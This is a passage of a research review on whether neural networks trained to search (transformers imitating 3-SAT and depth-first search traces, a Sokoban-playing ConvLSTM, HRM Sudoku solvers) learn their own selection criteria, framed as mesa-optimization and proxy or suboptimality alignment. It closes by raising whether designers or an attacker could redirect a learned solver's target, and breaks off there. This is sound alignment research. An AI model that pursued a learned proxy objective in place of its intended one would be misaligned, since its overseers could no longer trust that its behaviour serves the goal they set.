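An ordinary transformer trained on 5,000 traces with 50 variables learned such a rule. It solved 16.5% of test problems when given the whole trace, and 4.8% when given only the problem and the current state. Phua and colleagues also compared 28,420 pairs of cases with the same state but different histories. The network's preferred action was the same in only 71.4% of the pairs.

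They then trained on the same traces but blocked attention to earlier steps. The resulting network could base its decisions only on the current state, and it solved 93.4% of problems. An ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 separate states reached 93.0%, so the architecture can learn the right rule. The problem was that cumulative traces also fit rules that depend on history.

A transformer can therefore learn to verify, provided that its training or attention isolates the current state, at least when another program has already exposed the contradiction. Attempts to teach a network to recognize dead ends before the contradiction was exposed brought no benefit.

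This is the underdetermination that Hubinger and colleagues describe, applied to a solver's steps. The network was shown the whole method, but that didn't determine what it would learn. The wrong rule it learned was about when to give up on a branch, though, and nothing suggests that its search favored a different kind of solution.

### Depth-first search from curated traces

Ma and Sojoudi prove that, under suitable conditions, a two-layer transformer trained on traces of depth-first search learns the solver's procedure. The first layer copies each token's predecessor, so that each edge and each past move is available at a single position. The second layer has two attention heads. One gives each unvisited child of the current node a score of about *c*₁, and the other gives the node's parent a score of about *c*₂, with *c*₁ > *c*₂ > 0. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if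 there is one and otherwise returns to the parent.

They prove that training drives the network's error towards zero on every directed graph with *N* nodes, and on every valid trace in it. After training time *t*, the loss is at most a constant times

*t*^(−(*N*−1)/*N*).

In their experiment with 16 nodes, the measured rates agreed with the theory on 300 random graphs.

Ma and Sojoudi's theorem assumes that the first layer is fixed by hand and that only the weights that determine attention are trained in the second. All the training graphs have the same shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead ends, and the data include every way of numbering the nodes. The weights start from small, specially chosen values. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can find depth-first search when most of the structure is already in place, but it doesn't show that ordinary training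 finds it.

The learned scores don't favor short paths or depend on the target, which only determines where the search ends. In a graph with the routes S-A-T and S-B-C-T, the network gives A and B about the same score at S. If it goes to B, it returns the longer route, which is a correct result for depth-first search. Someone looking for a "fewest edges" criterion in this network wouldn't find one, even if the network had copied the solver perfectly.

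### Whose criterion an imitated search follows

Where researchers can tell, networks trained to imitate a solver's search mostly learn the solver's rules, sometimes incorrectly. The Sudoku network tracks the same constraints as its solver and fills forced cells first. The 3-SAT network replaced the solver's backtracking rule with one that depends on the search history. None of these studies found a network that ranked whole solutions by its own criterion. Searchformer's shorter traces come closest, but the researchers chose brevity as the criterion, and no one has shown that the network represents it.

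It remains unknown whether a network trained on A* traces compares the totals it writes. Editing the trace would be a simple test. Suppose the frontier holds one square with a total of 12 and another with a total of 14, and someone changes the first square's cost in the trace so that its total becomes 16. If the network then explores the second square, it uses the written totals, and anyone who can edit the trace can redirect the search. If it still explores the first, it probably chooses based on the maze itself rather than the numbers in the trace.

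## The Sokoban network: does the learned criterion match the reward?

A network trained by reward alone, unlike one trained on search traces, has no solver's criterion to copy, so any criterion it has is one that training happened to produce. The most detailed example is a network that plays Sokoban. Researchers have worked out much of how it plans, and they argue that it is a mesa-optimizer whose internal values differ from its reward.

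### A planner trained by reward

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network can learn to plan without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), holds a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers on neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It also carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue a plan instead of starting again.

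Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more levels from a harder set when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, although it received no new information while it waited.

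Taufeeque and colleagues trained the copy whose internals researchers later studied. Six waiting steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points, from 76.6% to 81.3%. This network has no action for doing nothing, so it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Six waiting steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that the network mostly walks in circles to gain time for planning. The researchers also trained versions that could do nothing for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more circling steps these versions replaced with doing nothing. Training thus made the network's behaviour sensitive to the penalty for a step, but this doesn't show that the network compares the penalties of its plans.

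The penalty of 0.1 per step isn't the only reason for the network to finish quickly. Training also discounted later rewards, so that a point counted for only 97% as much if it came one step later. Seen from the first move, the 10 points for finishing a level are worth about 3.0 if they come at step 40 and 1.7 if they come at step 60. The penalties for the 20 extra steps add up to only about 0.45, so the discount matters more than the penalty. Each training level also ended after 91 to 120 steps, whether or not the network had solved it. (Guez and colleagues list a step penalty of 0.01 for the original network, a tenth as large.)

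### Plans in the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network they had trained. For every square, they used linear probes to predict the direction of the player's next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked.

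To test whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which the player could push a box along either a short or a long path. Without intervention, the network took the short path. They then edited the activations to mark the squares on the short path as "never" and the start of the long path as the next move. After these edits, the network solved the level by the long path in 90.1% to 98.8% of the player levels and 56.2% to 80.6% of the box levels, depending on which layer they edited. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in at most about a third of cases.

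Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans in their own network on much harder levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. But they found no sign that the network held two plans at once or scored them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in their narrow sense.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same network and found more of what a search needs. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store future moves. They call these *path channels*. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a strong activation on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there.

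Small grids of weights, called kernels, carry activations between channels. The kernels that update the plan cover three by three squares, so a path can grow by only one square each time the network applies them. The network makes a plan as follows:

1. *Starting paths.* Kernels that read the picture of the level activate squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. *Extending them.* Other kernels activate the next square in a channel's direction, working forward from boxes and backward from targets. Separate kernels make turns by passing the activation to a channel for another direction. These have smaller weights than the kernels for straight lines, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
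3. *Stopping and pruning.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path from growing through them. The kernels that extend paths also carry the negative activations back along a path. This weakens it and lets an alternative grow.
4. *Choosing.* Where two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other. The stronger activation grows and the weaker one disappears.
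5. *Moving.* The network copies the box's path into channels for the player, picks out the next move and makes it.

When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel, where the competition in step 4 doesn't affect it. Once the player has pushed the first box across, the network transfers the plan for the second box to the short-term channels.

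A large 20-by-20 level shows how pruning works. The backward path from the target reaches a junction, continues straight up, meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall. Negative activation then spreads back from the second wall towards the junction. As the path weakens, a different path grows out of the junction and connects with the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

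### Testing the explanation

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. This removes a stored plan but keeps anything the network can work out immediately. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

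They also edited the channels directly to change the player's next move. An edit counted as a success if it worked for any of the alternative moves. By this generous measure, the earlier probe for box directions scores 82.5%, compared with 49.3% when each direction counted separately.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
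| channels that mark the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
| box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| box path channels | 86.3% |
| player path channels | 53.2% |
| activations along the earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| activations along the earlier player probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the output, where an intervention could change almost any network's move. The score for the box path channels is better evidence, because these channels hold the route itself. The player's path channels score lower partly because they only matter when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where the player was pushing one.

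The evidence for pruning is mixed. On 512 levels, the researchers looked for moments when a planned square suddenly weakened next to a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative activations having other functions in the short-term channels, such as suppressing a competing direction.

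To study competition between paths, the researchers built a level where a box could go right and then down, or down and then right. Both paths were active at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both paths stayed active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and kernels that extend paths, and most showed the same competition.

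### The longer-path test

The network usually chooses short paths, even though none of these steps measures path length. It starts extending all paths at the same time, so shorter ones connect first. If a path grows by one square at each end per round, a path of 7 squares connects after four rounds and a path of 13 after seven, which gives the shorter path time to suppress the longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by separating a path's length from the time it takes to reach the target. In their level, a box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both paths into the network's activations, each complete except for the last two squares before the target. Both paths then reached the target, and the network chose the 13-square path and deleted the other. When they instead left out three squares of the long path and two of the short one, the network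 chose the short one.

A network that compared total lengths would have chosen the path of 7 squares both times. The researchers conclude that the network prefers whichever valid path it can complete sooner. That fits the second trial, but in the first trial both paths had the same distance left to cover. The researchers say the longer path won there because the kernels for straight lines brought it to the target with a higher activation. The choice therefore seems to depend on both timing and activation strength.

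The test shows how the network comes to prefer short paths, but breadth-first search would behave in much the same way. Suppose someone stops a breadth-first search and puts two unfinished routes in its queue, one with 11 edges behind it and one with 5, each two edges from the goal. The program explores them in queue order, so it may well return the longer route. It normally returns a route with the fewest edges only because all its routes start together. This doesn't show that breadth-first search has the wrong objective, because the queue never reaches that state unless someone tampers with it.

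The Sokoban network might get into such a state during ordinary play, because it keeps its plan from one move to the next. Suppose a box has only a long path to its target until the player pushes another box out of the way and opens a short path. The long path is already complete, so its activations might suppress the short path before the short one connects.

An earlier experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that the network can give up an established plan. On a nearly empty level, they edited the activations for four steps to make the player follow a detour. Once they stopped, the network switched to a shorter path. But they edited only the activations at the square the player or box was on at the time, so the rest of the board may still have held the better plan. In the longer-path test, both paths were completely in place. The two experiments are therefore consistent, but neither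 shows what happens when a short path opens late.

### Squares and steps

The longer-path test compares the number of squares a box travels, but the reward penalizes each step the player takes. The two measures can rank paths differently because the player has to walk around a box to push it in a new direction. After pushing a box to the right, the player stands to its left and needs at least two steps to get below it and push it up.

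Suppose the box has to move three squares right and three up, and walls leave only two routes. One is a staircase that alternates between right and up. It has six squares and five turns, so it takes at least 6 + 5 × 2 = 16 steps. The other goes four squares up, three right and one down. It has eight squares but only two turns, so it can take as few as 8 + 2 × 2 = 12 steps. Choosing the route with fewer squares would take the player four more steps.

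The network's bias towards straight lines may therefore match the reward better than counting squares would. The match isn't exact, because the weights don't appear to add two steps for each turn, and obstacles can make the walk around a box much longer. In the longer-path test, the path of 7 squares would need three more turns than the path of 13 to take the player as many steps, if there was room to walk around the box at every turn. The network's choice of 13 squares was probably worse by the reward too, but the two lengths alone aren't enough to prove it.

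Such a mistake lowers the total reward only slightly, since six extra squares add 0.6 points in step penalties, before discounting, while solving the level earns 10. This helps explain why Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference between the network's values and its reward benign. Training also gave the network only a weak incentive to correct any mistakes of this size, as long as the player still finished in time.

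### Failures on larger boards

The network also fails on some large boards, but for a different reason. When a level requires pushing boxes through a long zigzag corridor, the network solves it on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and fails on all larger ones, regardless of how long it waits at the start. Its output layer accepts only boards of the size used in training, so the researchers replaced it with probes that read the next move from the activations. On medium-difficulty levels of the original size, the probes agreed with the output layer 77.9% of the time, so some failures on large boards may come from the probes.

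Another cause is that activations in the path channels faded as a path got longer. On a board of 40 by 40 squares, the network couldn't extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10 by 10 boards had never required stronger weights. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the junction. Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but their appendix shows that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop on the 40 by 40 level, while activations elsewhere on the board changed at random.

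This is a failure of capability. The network searched for a path to the right target but couldn't maintain a long enough plan, and the repair made the plan last longer without changing its criterion. Someone who saw only the player's moves could easily mistake this failure for a wrong objective, since the player pushes boxes competently through part of the corridor and then never finishes.

The fading complicates Taufeeque and colleagues' claim that the values in the path channels "do not capture plan length at all". If activations fade along a path, a longer path is weaker when it reaches the meeting point, and the competition between paths favours the stronger one. Distance would then act somewhat like a discount. The effect may be small on the boards used in training, where each half of a 13-square path is only about seven squares long. But writing the paths in by hand for the longer-path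 test could have removed it, because the long path didn't have to grow to its full length first. Repeating the test with paths that have faded as they would in normal play would show how much the fading matters.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their work establishes that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". There is now fairly good evidence that the network searches. In 2024, the researchers could find neither simultaneous plans nor a way of choosing between them. Both appear in the level with two equal paths, where removing the kernels between the two directions stopped the network from choosing.

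The objective is harder to identify. The researchers compare the path channels to a Q function, which gives a value to each action in each situation. Activation spreads from targets much as the prospect of a reward would, and obstacles spread the opposite activation. But these activations mostly represent whether a push belongs to a workable path from a box to a target. They resemble the sets of reachable vertices that Saparov and colleagues found in path-finding transformers, except that here activations of different strengths compete.

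If the objective is only what the path channels represent, it is something like "connect every box to a target" and omits the cost of steps, which would be a case of proxy alignment. If the objective also includes the order in which paths connect, it contains a preference for short paths and matches the reward much more closely. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-objective doesn't specify which of these to count. The longer-path test can't settle the question either, because it shows where the preference for short paths comes from, and the two readings differ only on whether that source is part of the objective.

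The network probably does represent length elsewhere, in its critic's estimate of the reward still to come. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict this estimate from the network's activations. Probes given activations from the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variation, and probes given only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well. The researchers think the network estimates future reward by counting the squares on its planned path. That count could be recovered from an average over the board, but their explanation is an inference from a correlation.

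If they are right, the network's value estimate includes the penalty for each step, but the network chooses paths without using that estimate. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's critic valued the area near the wall while its moves followed a different proxy. The Sokoban network's value estimate doesn't pick the next move during play, so someone who looked there for the network's objective would conclude that the objective matches the reward well without having examined how the network chooses.

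The explanation also leaves out parts of the network that might affect the length of its solutions. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The player sometimes moves one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first. This saves walking, but the researchers don't know how the network decides to do it. Their informal notes describe one channel that stores future positions and also seems to track time. Removing it made solutions slightly longer on some levels. These observations are too few to show that the network compares path lengths, but they make it premature to conclude that it doesn't.

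A better test of the mismatch would run the network, without altering its activations, on levels where a box has two possible routes, one with fewer turns but more steps for the player. If the bias towards straight lines outweighs the step penalty, the network should often take the route with more steps, even with extra time to plan. Researchers could then strengthen the kernels that make turns and see whether the network switches to the one with fewer steps.

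## Sudoku networks: what the iteration settles on

Researchers can study the Sokoban network's criterion by seeing which of two correct solutions it picks. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so they can study a Sudoku network's criterion only through how it handles incorrect grids. Networks that revise a whole grid many times produce many incorrect grids, and sometimes settle on one that breaks the rules.

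### A hidden state updated in a loop

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced HRM, a network of this kind with 27 million parameters. They trained it on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and about 1,000 altered copies of each, with the digits swapped or the grid rearranged in ways that preserve the rules. HRM takes in a puzzle and outputs all 81 digits together, without writing out any steps.

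The network keeps a hidden state, which holds a list of numbers for each cell. Let *x* be the encoded puzzle, *θ* the parameters and *zᵢ* the state after *i* rounds of revision, which Wang and colleagues call segments. Each segment computes

*zᵢ*₊₁ = *F*(*zᵢ*, *x*; *θ*).

The network applies the same function *F* up to 16 times. A final layer reads one digit per cell from the state.

Within a segment, a "low-level" part of the state changes four times and a "high-level" part twice. This hierarchy gave the network its name but seems to matter little. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a recurrent transformer with a single state that solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, slightly more than HRM. A transformer of similar size with only one pass solved at most 0.4%, so the performance depends on the repetition.

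During training, the loss compares the network's digits with the correct solution after every segment. The base objective is therefore to output the right digits, and it doesn't include the rules of Sudoku. At test time the network doesn't have the solution, so any criterion that guides its revisions must depend only on the puzzle and the current state.

A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged:

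*z*\* = *F*(*z*\*, *x*; *θ*).

Wang and colleagues assume that the state converges to a fixed point, because this makes training cheaper. Normally, gradient descent has to trace a parameter's effect through every earlier update. At a fixed point, the whole effect follows from the last update:

d*z*\*/d*θ* = (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ ∂*F*/∂*θ*,

where *J* measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one. Wang and colleagues simplify this further by leaving out the factor (*I* − *J*)⁻¹. For example, if *F*(*z*) = 0.5*z* + *θ*, the state settles at 2*θ*, so raising *θ* by 1 raises the fixed point by 2. The simplified formula gives 1, which has the right direction but half the size.

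Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objects in *Less is More* that HRM applies this formula after only a few updates, when the state is unlikely to have settled. The state was still changing even in a longer run that Wang and colleagues plotted.

### Solved puzzles that come undone

If a correct solution is a fixed point, the network should keep it after finding it. Ren and Liu (2026) tested this in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*. HRM solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. Once it has solved a puzzle, further segments don't change the answer.

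Ren and Liu then made much easier puzzles by hiding one row, or just one cell, of a complete grid. On these, the network's answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time. It sometimes had the correct grid after the first two segments, then changed it to a wrong one. On some puzzles with a single empty cell, it never produced the correct grid. HRM can make these errors because it outputs every cell again, including the clues, and nothing in its design forces it to copy them.

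Ren and Liu attribute these failures to training on hard puzzles alone, which gives the network little practice with grids that are almost complete. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9%, and the failures on simple puzzles disappeared.

The network's answers probably got worse with more time because it hadn't learned what to do with a nearly finished grid. They got worse only on puzzles unlike those in training, and training on easier examples removed the problem. Answers that get worse with more time can also be a sign of suboptimality alignment, in which a weak search hides a wrong objective, but that is unlikely here.

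The result rules out the simple account that the original network accepts a change only if it reduces the number of broken rules. Such a procedure would never leave a correct grid, because a correct grid breaks no rules.

### Sudden solutions and false attractors

Ren and Liu found that HRM's loss on an individual puzzle drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. Averaged over many puzzles, the loss falls smoothly from one segment to the next, as if the network improved each grid step by step. Sudden drops can produce this smooth average if they occur at different times. If each of 16 puzzles is solved in a different segment, the average falls by a sixteenth every time.

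They then plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation. On some puzzles the state reached the solution almost immediately, while on others it hovered near one point for several segments before jumping to the solution. In some failures it wandered or oscillated, and in others it settled on a fixed point with an incorrect grid.

Ren and Liu took one puzzle with both a correct and an incorrect fixed point and started the network from many states around them. It moved towards whichever point was closer. It found the solution in one or two segments when it started near the correct point, but stayed near the incorrect one for many segments or permanently when it started there. Both points are therefore *attractors*, which pull in nearby states. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM "guesses" by accepting the first fixed point it reaches.

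It is unclear how many failures end this way. Rodrigues and Kang followed 200 puzzles, and the network solved 93 of them. On the solved puzzles, the average change per segment shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09, but on the others the state kept oscillating. They present this as a quantitative counterpart to Ren and Liu's false attractors, yet a state that keeps moving hasn't reached a fixed point. It might be circling a false attractor or wandering with no attractor nearby, and neither paper reports how many failures are of each kind.

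### Counting broken rules

Ren and Liu suggest that the updates implicitly reduce a count of rule conflicts. Let *n*(*d*, *u*) be the number of times digit *d* occurs in *u*, which can be any row, column or box. Their count is

*E* = Σ*ᵤ* Σ*_d* max(0, *n*(*d*, *u*) − 1).

In a full grid, every surplus digit leaves another digit missing from the same row, column or box, so *E* also equals the total number of missing digits. It is zero only for legal grids, but it doesn't measure whether they match the clues. The solution to a different puzzle also has an *E* of zero, and HRM can overwrite clues, so a complete criterion would need a term for them.

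To test the idea, Ren and Liu returned to the puzzle with two attractors. They took hidden states from the plane that contains both, read out the grid for each state and computed *E*. *E* appeared to have a shallow local minimum at the false attractor. Along the line from there to the correct attractor, it rose slightly and then dropped to zero. This would help explain why the network gets stuck, but Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM optimizes this count.

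Their caution is justified, since they show this for only one puzzle and one plane. The high-level state alone has 81 × 512 = 41,472 numbers, so a point that is lowest within a plane may not be lowest in other directions. The ridge between the attractors could also have a simpler cause. States halfway between them may produce a mixture of the two grids, which will often break more rules than either grid does. *E* would then rise in the middle regardless of what the updates do.

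Finding some quantity that falls as the network runs wouldn't be enough either, because the number of remaining steps falls in any process that eventually stops. A stronger test would be to record *E* after every segment on thousands of puzzles and check whether it predicts the network's next change better than another criterion, such as the number of clashing pairs.

### A trap in a four-by-four grid

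Even if HRM did minimize *E*, it could get stuck on a wrong grid. A Sudoku with the digits 1 to 4 and two-by-two boxes is small enough to show this by hand. Here only the first two cells are empty:

```
_ _ 3 4
3 4 1 2
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

The columns show that the missing digits are 1 and 2, in that order. If a solver enters 2 and 1 instead, the top row and the top left box still contain all four digits, but the first column has two 2s and the second has two 1s, so *E* is 2.

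Changing the first cell to 1 repairs the first column but puts two 1s in the row and two in the box. The second column still has two 1s, so *E* rises to 3. Changing the second cell to 2 also gives 3, and the other four possible changes all give 4. A solver that changes one cell at a time and never accepts a higher count will never leave this unsolved grid, even though its criterion is correct. To reach the solution, it has to let *E* rise from 2 to 3 before it falls to 0, which is the same kind of ridge that Ren and Liu found.

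HRM can change all the cells in one update, but simultaneous changes can fail too. Suppose both cells start at 1, and in each round each cell takes the digit that would give the lowest *E* if the other cell stayed the same. Both change to 2, then both change back to 1, and the solver alternates between these two grids forever.

### Wrong objective or poor optimization

A wrong fixed point could therefore have two causes. The network's criterion may rank the wrong grid at least as high as the solution, or it may rank the solution highest but the network's procedure can't reach it. Two of Ren and Liu's remedies provide some evidence about which cause is at work, because they give the network more attempts without further training.

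The first of these is *relabelling*. The researchers swap the digits of a puzzle consistently, for example by turning every 1 into a 5 and every 5 into a 1. They make nine versions this way, run the network on each, translate the answers back and take a majority vote. The other, *bootstrapping*, runs ten versions of the network saved about 1,000 training steps apart during the second half of its training, and takes a vote. Only runs that the network itself ends within the limit count in the vote.

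| Method | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| original HRM | 55.0% |
| easier training examples | 59.9% |
| bootstrapping | 64.2% |
| relabelling | 73.2% |
| easier examples and relabelling | 78.4% |
| easier examples and bootstrapping | 79.3% |
| bootstrapping and relabelling | 85.4% |
| all three | 96.9% |

Relabelling the digits is the most informative test. It doesn't change the parameters or which cells conflict, so *E* is the same for a grid and its relabelled version. If HRM failed because it followed a wrong criterion that ignored digit names, it would favour the same wrong grid, relabelled, in every version. Instead, it found the solution often enough for the correct answer to win the vote on many puzzles it had failed before. This suggests that those failures came from poor optimization rather than that kind of wrong criterion.

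A third possibility is that HRM has no criterion for ranking grids. Its updates might be a set of learned reactions that lead to the solution from some starting points but not others. Relabelling would help in that case too. It isn't clear that HRM searches in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, since it revises a single state and no one has shown that this state holds several candidate grids.

HRM does contain one explicit evaluation, in the output that determines when to stop. Wang and colleagues trained this output to predict whether the current grid is correct, so its target closely matches the base objective. But it only ends the revision and doesn't select the changes. Like the Sokoban network's value estimate, it could be accurate even if the part that produces the solution follows some other rule.

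Mazes leave more room for a wrong criterion, because a path can be valid without being the shortest. In Ren and Liu's tests, HRM's output matched the reference shortest path in 74.5% of hard 30-by-30 mazes. Rodrigues and Kang tested the released network and found that about 93% of its outputs were valid paths. These figures suggest that nearly a fifth of its answers are valid paths that differ from the reference. Some may be equally short, which would be harmless. If many are longer, they would be the best place to look for a preference other than "fewest steps". Ren and Liu found few false attractors in mazes, where most failures came from states that kept changing.

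### Successors to HRM

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model drops the fixed-point assumption. It uses a single two-layer network, with 5 million parameters in the Sudoku version, and keeps a proposed answer separate from its working state. It repeatedly revises the working state and then the answer. Training traces errors back through a full round of these updates instead of only the last ones. The model solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, but only 56.5% when trained with HRM's simplified formula. Much of HRM's weakness may therefore come from the simplification that made training less demanding, rather than from repeated revision.

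Ren and Liu describe their 96.9% as the best result on the test, but it isn't directly comparable with the Tiny Recursive Model's result because they ran ten saved networks on nine versions of each puzzle, or 90 runs per puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang note that a later solver, *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), adds randomness to the path of the hidden state. This could help a network leave a false attractor.

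*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) uses the same 1,000 training puzzles and 1,000 altered copies of each. Stability is much more important when a solver runs for tens of thousands of iterations. If a network had a 0.1% chance of spoiling a correct grid in each iteration and never recovered, it would keep 98% of its solutions over 16 iterations but almost none over 10,000.

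### Looking for the conflict count in the activations

If HRM reduces conflicts, its state should represent them in a form that affects the next update. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to predict whether a cell's digit occurs more than once in its row, column or box. The probes were about 74% accurate after the first segment and about 88% after the last. The probe directions for rows, columns and boxes were almost the same (cosine similarity of about 0.95). The state therefore seems to encode that a cell is in conflict, but not clearly which rule it breaks.

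These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how common conflicts are. A probe for whether a cell is correct reached 82.5%, but a classifier that always answered "correct" would do about as well, since the network got 81.8% of cells right in a test on 1,000 puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang don't report this kind of baseline for the conflict probes.

They then removed the probes' directions from the state. If *w* is a direction of length 1, this replaces the state *z* at each cell by

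*z* − (*z·w*)*w*,

which sets the probe's reading along *w* to zero. Performance changed little, and removing random directions had a similar effect. The network therefore doesn't depend on these particular directions more than on others.

The network may still use conflicts despite this result. Another probe could read the digit in each cell with 98.9% accuracy, so the network could work out a deleted conflict signal again from the digits. The signal might also exist in several directions. In the Sudoku model trained on solver traces, changing the readings for which digits were present altered almost every choice, but that experiment wrote in false information instead of deleting true information. Researchers could do the same with HRM by marking a correct cell as conflicting and seeing whether the network revises it.

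Larger interventions had clear effects. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level state with one from a different puzzle, cell accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points at the steps they report in detail, and the output moved towards the other puzzle, even overwriting some clues. The high-level state thus carries the grid that the network is revising, but it isn't clear what determines the revisions.

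Rodrigues and Kang also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. No feature stood for a single rule. They suspected that the simplified training formula might have scattered the information, so they trained another HRM by tracing errors back through all the updates in a segment. Removing features from this network lowered accuracy far more, by about 29.6 points, but the most active features again mattered no more than random ones.

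They conclude that HRM's computation is spread widely over its state. If so, an objective might exist only in the combined effect of the whole update, with no separate component that scores a grid. These experiments can't distinguish such a network from one without an objective.

### Solvers with an explicit criterion

Other Sudoku solvers use a criterion that researchers wrote down or can evaluate directly. *Self-Supervised Transformers as Iterative Solution Improvers for Constraint Satisfaction* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ConsFormer, a transformer that learns from broken rules instead of correct solutions. In training, it revises a randomly filled grid once, and the loss penalizes the remaining conflicts. At test time, it revises its own output repeatedly, without changing the clues, until the grid is legal or it reaches a limit.

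For a full grid, the penalty for one row, column or box starts from

*p* = Σ*_d* |1 − *n*(*d*, *u*)|.

This counts both surplus and missing digits, so it is twice what the same row, column or box adds to *E*. Xu and colleagues then square it. If only rows are counted, with equal weights, one row missing two digits has a penalty of 4² = 16, while two rows missing one digit each have a total penalty of 2² + 2² = 8. *E* is the same in both cases.

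ConsFormer solved all 1,000 ordinary test puzzles. On a harder set, it solved 65.88% after 2,000 revisions and 77.74% after 10,000. When it revised every empty cell in every round, it solved about 20% of the ordinary puzzles and then stopped improving. When each cell had only a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of changing, it solved nearly all of them within 50 rounds. In the four-by-four example, changing one randomly chosen cell also breaks the endless alternation, but it leads to the solution only if the solver picks the second cell. A network trained on a correct criterion can still stall, which is another reason not to infer from HRM's failures that its objective is wrong.

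The penalty isn't part of the trained network, though, and ConsFormer may have learned to revise grids without counting conflicts.

Masked diffusion models, by contrast, apply an explicit criterion while they run. They can fill in blanks in any order, and a common rule is to fill the cell where the model gives its preferred digit the highest probability. This rule uses confidence as a proxy for correctness. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) found that the proxy worked fairly well on Sudoku-Extreme. A model with standard training filled 62.9% of blank cells correctly in order of confidence and 56.5% in random order. On the hardest 1% of puzzles, however, confidence order did slightly worse than random order, with 35.7% correct against 37.0%.

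Training the model on the partly filled grids that this order produces raised its accuracy to 75.3% overall and 60.9% on the hardest puzzles. In mazes with very long corridors, the same kind of training lowered the share completed correctly in order of confidence from 93.0% to 67.5%, though the retrained model completed 98.5% when it filled in dead ends first. It could solve most of these mazes, but choosing cells by confidence made it commit to them too early. Researchers could replace this criterion without changing the network, so they could separate errors caused by the criterion from the network's own.

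Energy-based solvers also learn to score answers. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024), the network assigns each candidate answer a number, called its energy, and the solver revises the answer to lower the energy. Xu and colleagues cite results in which this solver got 99.4% of ordinary puzzles right and 62.1% of harder ones.

The energy is learned, so it can be wrong, but researchers can compute it for any grid. For each of the 37.9% of harder puzzles that the solver failed, they could compare the energy of its answer with that of the correct solution. The error is in the learned objective if the solver's answer has lower energy, and in the search if the correct solution does.

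## Whether the target can be changed after training

If a learned solver ranks a wrong answer above the right one, its designers will want to change its criterion, and an attacker might want to change a correct one. The view that a search with a fixed objective is safe assumes that neither can do so. They could try in four ways: by giving the network a different input, editing its activations, training its weights further, or teaching the skill to a model that also does other tasks. Any of these might change the instance target without changing the selection criterion.

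### A new target in the input

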